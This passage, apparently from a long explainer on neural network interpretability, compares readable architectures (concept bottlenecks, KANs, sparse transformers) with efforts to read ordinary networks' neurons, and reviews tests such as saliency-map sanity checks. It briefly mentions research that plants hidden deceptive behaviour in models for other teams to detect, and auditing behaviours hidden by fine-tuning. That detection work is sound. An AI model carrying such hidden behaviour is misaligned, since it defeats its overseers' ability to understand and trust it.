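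The argument about secrecy is stronger for the most capable models than for interpretability research. OpenAI published its work on sparse transformers, and outside researchers have since analysed one of the models. Guide Labs released the weights of Steerling-8B. But companies choose what to publish and can stop at any time. A university group is also freer to spend years on a theory that may never improve a product.

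The research at Stanford and MIT is limited mainly by money for computing. If the Simons collaboration divided its maximum of $2 million a year equally among its 17 investigators, each would get about $118,000 a year before university overheads, not much more than the cost of one of Allen-Zhu's large training runs. This helps to explain why so much of the work uses small images, artificial tasks or networks that fit on one processor. Ganguli's theory needs little computing, but its tests used pictures no more than 64 pixels across.

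Researchers also need access to a model's activations to use directions, interchange interventions or sparse autoencoders, but companies that sell access to their best models usually provide only the output. The MIT researchers who extracted concepts from image classifiers could use GPT-4.1 to label their pictures, but could not have applied their method to GPT-4.1 itself. Douglas's group in the Simons collaboration uses mathematics models whose developers have released everything, including the training data and copies saved at each stage of training. This lets the group check how closely a problem the model solved resembles something in the training data, which outsiders can't do with a closed model.

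Universities also lose researchers to companies, including Geiger, who did much of the work on causal abstraction at Stanford. The Simons collaboration's member list gives Yasaman Bahri's affiliation as the University of Maryland, while the programme of its 2026 meeting gives it as Google. Such moves don't always end academic work, as Geiger's teaching at Stanford and Bahri's talk at the meeting show. Some private funding is available to those who stay. Schmidt Sciences' *AI Interpretability* describes a programme for academics and nonprofit groups in which one team builds models with hidden deceptive behaviour and another has to detect it without being told what to look for.

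## How interpretable designs are tested and compared

In the Schmidt Sciences programme, one team hides a behaviour in a model and can then check whether the other team has found it. Researchers who call a design interpretable rarely have a known answer like this to check against. They usually report something they can count, such as the share of weights that are zero, the number of separate modules or the number of concepts behind each prediction.

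A low count doesn't show that anyone understands the parts. A rule with three conditions is easy to follow if they concern age and past arrests, and useless if they concern coordinates 14, 203 and 671 of a running vector. It doesn't show that the explanation is true either. Pruning gave small, tidy circuits in Drori's sparse models, but some of their nodes behaved differently in the full models. Researchers therefore interfere with the model, or ask people what it will do:

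| Test | What the researcher does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Keeps only the named parts | OpenAI's 12-node circuit still closes strings when every other node is frozen |
| Necessity | Removes the named parts | Deleting a circuit's nodes badly damages the model's performance on the task |
| Intervention | Changes a part and predicts the result | Replacing a partial sum of 3 with 9 should change the answer from 6 to 12 |
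| Human prediction | Asks people what the model will do | People predicted a self-driving car better when they saw its concepts |

Tests of sufficiency and necessity can give different results. Suppose a building has two smoke detectors, and either one can set off the alarm. Each detector is sufficient, but neither is necessary because the other would still work. The power supply is necessary, but it doesn't explain how the alarm recognises smoke. An intervention gives stronger evidence when the researcher predicts a specific result, because a wrong account is unlikely to predict the right number repeatedly.

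Human prediction is the only test that measures understanding directly, and few developers of the designs described so far have tried it. A review, *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), mentions extensive experiments with people on readable models and post-hoc explanations that had "sometimes nonintuitive results". A developer's impression that a model looks clear is therefore weak evidence that other people will understand it.

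### Pictures that stay the same when the network changes

A saliency map is a post-hoc explanation that highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered to an image classifier. People used to judge such maps largely by whether they looked reasonable. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, showed why this is risky. (Julius Adebayo later helped to design Steerling.)

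The first check replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working back layer by layer, and recomputes the map each time. The second check shuffles the labels on the training images and trains a new network until it has memorised over 95% of them. That network does no better than chance on new images. If a map explains what a network has learned, it should change a great deal in both cases.

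| Method | Map after randomising the weights |
|---|---|
| Gradient, GradCAM | Changed |
| Guided backpropagation, Guided GradCAM | Stayed almost the same |
| Integrated gradients, gradient × input | Lost its pattern of positive and negative values but looked much the same |

Multiplying by the input explains the last row. In a picture of a handwritten digit, the background pixels are 0 and the strokes are close to 1. If three pixels have values 0, 1 and 1, and a trained network's gradients are 0.4, 0.9 and −0.2, the map is 0, 0.9 and −0.2. With random gradients of −0.7, −0.3 and 0.8, the map is 0, −0.3 and 0.8. In both maps the background is blank and the strokes show up, so a viewer sees the digit and assumes that the network detected it. Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network. Its pictures looked very similar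 to some of the saliency maps.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argued in response that the results depend on the task. When images contained several objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed a modified version of the checks. Failing the original check is therefore a reason to be cautious about a method, but it doesn't prove that the method ignores the network on every task.

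Readable designs need the same kind of check. For example, Alves and Vicente tested untrained KANs and showed that the trained curves were simple partly because the grid was coarse.

### Many readings of one network

An explanation can depend on the trained weights and still be only one of many that fit. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They wanted to know which logic gates the network uses and where, and it is small enough for a program to try every possible circuit.

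To see how the answer can be ambiguous, suppose that a hidden unit simply adds the two inputs:

| Inputs | Activation | "On" above 0.5 | "On" above 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The unit is an OR gate with the lower threshold and an AND gate with the higher one. Both interpretations fit its activations perfectly.

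In the XOR network, 85 different circuits computed the right answer when run alone. On average, each could be consistently interpreted as logic gates in about 536 ways, for a total of more than 45,000 interpretations. Méloux and colleagues also started from an algorithm and looked for units that passed every interchange intervention for it. They found 159 perfect matches across two algorithms, including some for each.

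The problem was worse in larger networks. Widening the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of circuit readings from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number, but neither that nor preferring the smallest circuit solved the problem. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

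These are toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may be different, though they think someone would have to show why. They also consider the pragmatic view that an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict and control the model. This is reasonable for a radiologist who wants to correct a score, but less reassuring for someone who needs to know how a model will behave in unfamiliar situations, because two explanations that lead to the same predictions on every input tested so far may lead to different ones on the next.

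A design can remove some of the ambiguity by fixing a variable's location before training. In a concept bottleneck, the designer chooses which unit represents bone spurs, so nobody has to search for it, although its score may also contain other information because of leakage. In a weight-sparse transformer, researchers find a circuit by pruning after training. To claim it is the model's only circuit for a task, they would have to rule out others that pass the same tests.

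Repeating the training can also produce a different network that is just as accurate. Madsen and colleagues cite a 2022 finding by Brunet and co-workers that two such networks can have contradictory explanations, with a feature counting for an outcome in one and against it in the other. Madsen and colleagues argue that Steerling's training narrows the range of possible models. Its labels push every run towards the same named concepts, but the unknown concepts have no labels and could differ between runs.

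### Rudin's case against the trade-off

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, treats the existence of many equally good models as an opportunity, because some of them may be simple. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. One example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. It needs over 130 pieces of information. A program called CORELS found a model that predicts an arrest within two years if any of three rules applies:

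- the person is male and aged 18 to 20
- the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences
- the person has more than three prior offences

On data from Broward County in Florida, the two had similar error rates. CORELS chooses its rules by minimising

share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only when doing so cuts the error by at least one percentage point. However, we can learn little about neural networks from the comparison with COMPAS. As Rudin points out, experts designed COMPAS by hand, and it would probably be readable if the company published it.

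Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, give a better comparison. They predicted loan defaults from 23 facts about each person's credit history:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random forest (many decision trees combined) | 69.7% |
| Eight-layer neural network | 72.2% |
| Boosted decision trees | 72.3% |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% |
| Two-layer additive risk model, designed to be readable | 73.8% |

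Each figure varied by about two points across test sets, so most of these differences mean little. A program took 8.1 seconds to find a single decision tree with seven endpoints that was about 72% accurate. The company that supplied the data had held a contest to explain black-box models because it believed no readable model would be accurate enough.

Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, attributes such results to noise. When outcomes depend partly on chance, no model can predict them perfectly, and many different models do about equally well. A large set of good models is likely to include a simple one if simple functions can approximate the complex ones well.

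Rudin limits the argument to noisy problems, mostly with tabular data, and accepts that complex networks dominate vision and language. Rudin classes both as noiseless, since a picture of a chair always shows a chair. But predicting the next word is noisy, because several words can follow the same text. The argument's proviso about approximation probably fails there, since nobody has found a short list of named quantities that closely approximates what a large language model computes.

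A simple model can also improve accuracy indirectly. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the results exposed errors in the data and false assumptions, and correcting them improved the predictions more than changing the algorithm would have.

A readable model explains only its own predictions. A bank could read one correctly and still be wrong about why people default, because models of the same data can rely on different variables. In the credit data, scrambling an external risk estimate raised the boosted trees' loss by 18% and the additive model's by 1%. Scrambling a measure of revolving debt raised logistic regression's loss by 23% and did not change the additive model's loss.

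The evidence that interpretability reduces performance or efficiency is much stronger for language models. Weight-sparse transformers need far more computation than dense ones of similar ability, and Steerling's concept layer increases the loss at every scale tested. Gao and colleagues use the term "alignment tax" for the lost flexibility or extra labelling that results when a model's variables have to match human concepts.

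### Five language models on one small backbone

In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) argue that the trade-off is "an artefact of model design", even in language. They define a model as interpretable if its concepts mean what the user thinks they mean, its output depends on the input only through those concepts, and it combines them in a way simple enough for the user to follow.

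The first condition concerns order more than exact scores. Suppose people rate the sizes of three apples as 1.0, 1.1 and 3.0. A model that gives 1.1, 1.0 and 3.0 has a small average error but puts the first two in the wrong order. One that gives 2, 4 and 9 has a large error but ranks all three correctly, so Barbiero and colleagues would say that it represents "size" better. In their test, an ordinary network had the lowest average error but made the most ordering mistakes.

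A pure concept bottleneck meets the second condition but loses information. The researchers' own design, ICRM, restores it with a residual:

logits = concept part + residual

The concept part trains on its own loss, without the residual. The residual learns to correct the concept part's predictions, but training blocks the residual's gradients from reaching the concept part. An extra loss term encourages the residual to stay the same when a user changes a concept. If setting "round" to zero lowers the concept part's logit for "apple" by 0.5, the full model's logit should also drop by 0.5.

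The comparison used a GPT-2-style network with four layers, trained on simple children's stories with 623 concepts and a vocabulary of 2,000 tokens:

| Model | Parameters | Perplexity | Effect of changing a concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.2 million | Baseline | No concepts |
| Pure bottleneck | 4.9 million | More than ten times the baseline | Strongest |
| Bottleneck with unrestricted residual | 9.8 million | Within a small factor of the baseline | About a third of the pure bottleneck's |
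| Steerling-like | 6.1 million | Within a small factor of the baseline | Weakest |
| ICRM | 6.0 million | Lowest of the four concept models | About two thirds of the pure bottleneck's |

The abstract states that the new models "match" ordinary ones, but the results section claims only that a residual closes most of the gap. When the researchers switched off ICRM's residual, its perplexity returned to roughly the level of the pure bottleneck. ICRM therefore contains a readable model, but its fluency depends on the residual, whose contents nobody has named. This design makes the performance lost to readability easy to measure but does not eliminate the loss.

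The Steerling-like model came last, but the researchers changed its concepts by injecting a vector into its early layers, whereas in the other models they changed the concept's activation directly. In another test, suppressing a group of concepts in the Steerling-like model pushed the probability of the related words close to zero, the sharpest effect of any design. All five models were about a thousand times smaller than Steerling-8B, and the team that ran the comparison had designed the one that did best. The experiments involved no users. Barbiero and colleagues think user studies are unnecessary for formal properties, but accept that a claim about what people can predict would need them.

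They also examined the released Steerling-8B and found that about 500 of its named concepts accounted for nearly all of the dependence they measured. That is still too many to inspect for every word, and cutting the number to 16 made the predictions worse. The calculation excluded the unknown concepts, so it doesn't show how much of an ordinary prediction comes from the named ones.

### Three separate costs

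Claims about the price of interpretability often mix up three quantities. One is the extra loss when two designs use the same amount of computation. Another is the time and money that training takes, which also depends on how well the design suits the hardware. The last is the cost of labelling the data. Developers have measured different costs for different families:

| Family | Loss at equal computation | Training expense | Labelling |
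|---|---|---|---|
| KANs | Measured on small tasks | Measured, with reports of 1.36 to 100 times slower | None |
| Concept bottlenecks for images | Accuracy compared, but computation not matched | Rarely reported | $370 to $9,250 for ImageNet with the MIT method |
| Steerling | Measured in small models, extrapolated to the full size | Computation reported, but no matched full-size model | 44 million chunks tagged by a language model |
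| Backpacks and prototypes | Compared on the same data instead | Partly measured | None |
| Weight-sparse transformers | Measured as the extra computation needed for equal ability | 100 to 1,000 times more computation | None for training, but about a day of a researcher's time per circuit |
| Gradient routing | Measured in small models | 5% to 6% more computation in one version | Labels for some of the data |

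Vision-language models can label data cheaply, but the labels can be poor. Barbiero and colleagues coloured a handwritten digit in increasingly strong shades of red and tested whether three of these models could rank the pictures. All three made many mistakes, and two of them sometimes changed their answer when the same two pictures swapped places. For one of these models, the researchers got a perfect ranking by matching each picture to the most similar of a set of examples in known order. The information was therefore stored in the model, even though its answers did not reliably reflect it.

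The table also omits the work of deciding what "readable" should mean in a particular field. Rudin warns that this work takes expert knowledge as well as computation, and that many organisations have no analysts trained to do it.

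## Whether ordinary networks need redesigning

Nearly every design described so far reduces accuracy or requires extra computation or labelling, which is hard to justify if people can already read ordinary networks well enough. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued that people can in his October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He had helped to find the evidence that convinced many researchers, himself included, that networks pack unrelated features into the same neurons, but he now thinks they misread that evidence.

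### A neuron for cats and cars

The most famous polysemantic neuron is in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, and responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Superposition seemed to explain this, so there was no reason to ask what cats and cars have in common. According to *Media Monitor*, Cammarata now says that both contain a V shape, which the neuron detects.

The two accounts predict different responses. A V detector should respond to a V on a road sign, and its response to a picture of a cat should weaken if someone paints over the V in the picture. A neuron that stores cats and cars as separate items should not respond to the sign.

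A second example came from a circuit that Cammarata and Chris Olah found in 2019, in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the car feature in this combination of neurons, and that later neurons read it back out. Cammarata now reports that nothing in the network reads the combination, and knows of no other published circuit with this structure.

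He proposes "recursive generalization" instead of arbitrary packing. In this account, a neuron comes to respond to new patterns during training that are related to those it already responds to. One neuron first responded to the letter pair "iy", then also to "diy", and later to the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last of these patterns would call the neuron polysemantic.

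The strongest evidence in the essay comes from retraining InceptionV1. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. Retraining it at the same size and on the same data, but with later architectural improvements meant to help deep layers learn, made 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. Cammarata trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small ones had coarser neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, rather than the mixtures of unrelated things that superposition would predict.

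This result also gives some support to people who want to redesign networks, since a change of architecture made the last layer understandable. Unlike the redesigns they propose, this change wasn't made for that purpose, and it had no drawbacks.

### One main job per neuron

Language models looked even less promising in 2023. Anthropic researchers scored the median neuron of a one-layer model 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and researchers on an OpenAI project that Cammarata started could interpret about 1.7% of neurons by their most generous measure.

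In many current models, a feed-forward neuron multiplies two numbers, so its activation can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive. Cammarata counts the positive and negative directions, which he calls poles, separately. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, he estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job and about 7% have two related ones. He and his colleagues do not yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%.

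The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines, which a strict rater might count as separate jobs. An automated tool had found "unrelated jobs" for the same neuron because it looked only at the preceding text. It missed that the neuron was often detecting that "boat" came next. Cammarata himself warns against treating the score as precise.

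He expects AI agents to do most of the remaining work by running experiments on large numbers of neurons. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They had agents write a description of each neuron they studied, then tested the descriptions. A judge model given a description could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage. The test was fairly easy because the comparison was with random text. Even a description as loose as "American places" would separate most passages about Colorado from random ones.

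A harder test was to delete a neuron and put back activations that a model had simulated, token by token, from the description alone. In the range where the neuron fires strongly, this repaired 73% of the damage that the method could repair. Agents also used descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of ten billion tokens. Most neurons had a single function or one dominant function, though Tigges and colleagues accept that some are genuinely polysemantic.

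Researchers outside Goodfire have found similar results by looking at what a neuron adds to the running vector instead of what activates it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, written in Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active for both John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and John, the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron adds "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

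A few neurons can also be enough for a small piece of behaviour. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) identifies six neurons, in six layers, that make words starting with a vowel more likely after "an". The model's predictions stayed nearly the same when every feed-forward neuron in those layers was removed except these six and four that are always on. Attention and the other layers stayed in place, so the six neurons are not the whole mechanism.

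*DUNE* (2026) gives three counter-examples, all neurons in a Gemma model that are hard to capture in one description. One of them responds to both mathematical notation and everyday prose, yet its automated interpretability score was 0.93, so a neuron can score highly even when it responds to a mixture of things. The model has only 270 million parameters, far fewer than the models Cammarata relies on.

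### What a label for every neuron leaves out

Chris Potts of Stanford, one of the developers of causal abstraction, told MIT Technology Review that the essay is little more than a hunch and doesn't make the underlying problems easier, according to *Media Monitor*. The companion paper, which came out three weeks later, partly answers the first criticism. Another critic, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, wrote that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. He put the share of the best models' internal computation that anyone understands at under 0.01%.

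Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, because they measure different things. Someone can know that one neuron stands for Dallas and another for Texas without knowing whether the model used Texas as an intermediate step to reach "Austin". Cammarata also calls it an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

The number of neurons involved makes this worse. Tigges and colleagues found that they could switch off the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations with a rise of only 2.9% in the loss. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed the same rise in 23 open models and counted the neurons each still needed. Larger models needed a smaller share but a larger number:

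| Dense family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

If each of the 286,000 neurons had a ten-word description, explaining one token would take nearly three million words. A reader would need a way to pick out the few neurons that matter for a given question. The Goodfire figure also left out a "shared expert" that processes every token. When inneratom-ai included it, the same rule kept about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%.

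Even clean neurons must pass information through the running vector, which has far fewer coordinates than the model has neurons. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the running vector but not in the neurons, partly because superposition everywhere would create too much interference. If so, Cammarata could be right about neurons, but a KAN or any other layer that reads single coordinates of the running vector would still be hard to interpret.

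The Dallas example came from Anthropic's attribution graphs, a more direct attempt to follow an ordinary model from prompt to answer. Researchers train a stand-in for the model's feed-forward layers, with features that are easier to name, and then map how those features strengthened or weakened each other on one prompt. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) reports satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts tried. Even the successful graphs captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms at work, and the stand-in does not exactly match the original.

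### Prompts nobody has tried

Safety researchers mostly want to know what a model will do in situations they have not seen. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) therefore asks which texts Goodfire used and whether its descriptions would still hold for nonsense text, patterns the model has to learn from the prompt, and attempts to break its safety training. A simple test would be whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

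This worry has a precedent. In 2021, researchers found a convincing pattern in the sentences that most activated a neuron in BERT, but in another dataset, the sentences that most activated it were quite different and lacked the pattern.

Interpretability methods can also give plausible explanations of networks that have learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) collects cases where probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses did this for networks with random weights. The title refers to a study in which researchers scanned the brain of a dead salmon and found signs of social emotion using the standard analysis of the time. Tigges and colleagues compared neurons with random directions in the same model. Running the agents on an untrained copy as well would test how much of a description's success comes from training.

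### Whether the computation has a readable form at all

AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) objects to the whole enterprise on the grounds that a large model is a complex system, with countless weak connections, and may not work by steps that a person could grasp. Similarly, meteorologists don't predict the weather by tracing molecules, and psychologists don't explain a decision neuron by neuron. A large model's weights take up terabytes, while a paragraph of explanation takes up about a kilobyte. If a description that short could capture the model's behaviour, engineers could presumably have built a much smaller model. A summary has to leave out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

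The commentary supports this with past results from the field. DeepMind researchers spent months on one circuit in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, and the parts they had identified did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent, and DeepMind made them a lower priority.

The objection applies to redesigned models too. If a skill has no compact description, requiring the model to perform it with readable parts will either destroy the skill or push it into a part nobody can read. Something like this happened with ICRM, whose fluency depended on its unnamed residual.

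One reply is that an explanation can cover one behaviour without summarising the whole model. The bracket circuit in OpenAI's sparse transformer fits on a page, and researchers used it to predict a rare error, in which the model closes long nested lists wrongly. This is a counterexample to the claim that short explanations must miss rare cases, although it covers only one simple task in a small model.

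Another reply is that the comparison with weather holds, but meteorologists do use mechanisms, at the level of fronts and pressure systems. Researchers can use causal abstraction to test explanations of networks at a similarly high level. AI Frontiers itself recommends working from the top down, with directions that span many neurons, and reports that these directions have been used to make models more honest and harder to attack. The concept layer in the self-driving car is closer to this approach than to a neuron-by-neuron explanation. The objection is therefore most serious for people who hope to understand everything a model does.

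Some researchers have given up that hope but still work on interpretability. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how a Google DeepMind team moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to specific safety problems where it could measure progress. Using neurons for such problems has had mixed results. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that using neurons to steer open models worked about as well as using trained methods, and that neurons helped an auditor find behaviours hidden by fine-tuning. Neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

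### Three bets and how they could fail

Researchers can redesign the model, read the ordinary one, or build a readable model to explain an ordinary one, as OpenAI tried to do with its bridges. Each choice is a bet on how networks behave:

| Choice | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Redesign the model | The cost of readable parts stays affordable as models grow, and explanations pass tests that those of ordinary models fail | The cost grows with size, or people predict ordinary models just as well from descriptions of their neurons |
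| Read the ordinary model | Descriptions hold on strange and hostile prompts, and agents can find the few neurons that matter for a question | Descriptions fail on such prompts, or do equally well on untrained networks |
| Explain it with a readable model | A change worked out in the readable model has the predicted effect at each step in the ordinary one | The two models reach the same answers by different steps |

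Cammarata's evidence most weakens the case for redesign when the only goal is neurons with recognisable meanings. If an ordinary neuron already has one main function, a special architecture loses much of its benefit. The evidence is a weaker argument against weight sparsity, because sparsity limits how many connections a reader has to follow. In the study of single weights, descriptions held up more often in a sparse model than in a comparable dense one, though they failed for most weights in both.

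The argument that ordinary networks don't need redesigning hardly applies to concept bottlenecks in medicine, where a radiologist's correction has to change the prediction. An ordinary network may contain a neuron that responds specifically to bone spurs, but the same information can reach the output by other routes, so correcting that neuron may change the prediction very little.
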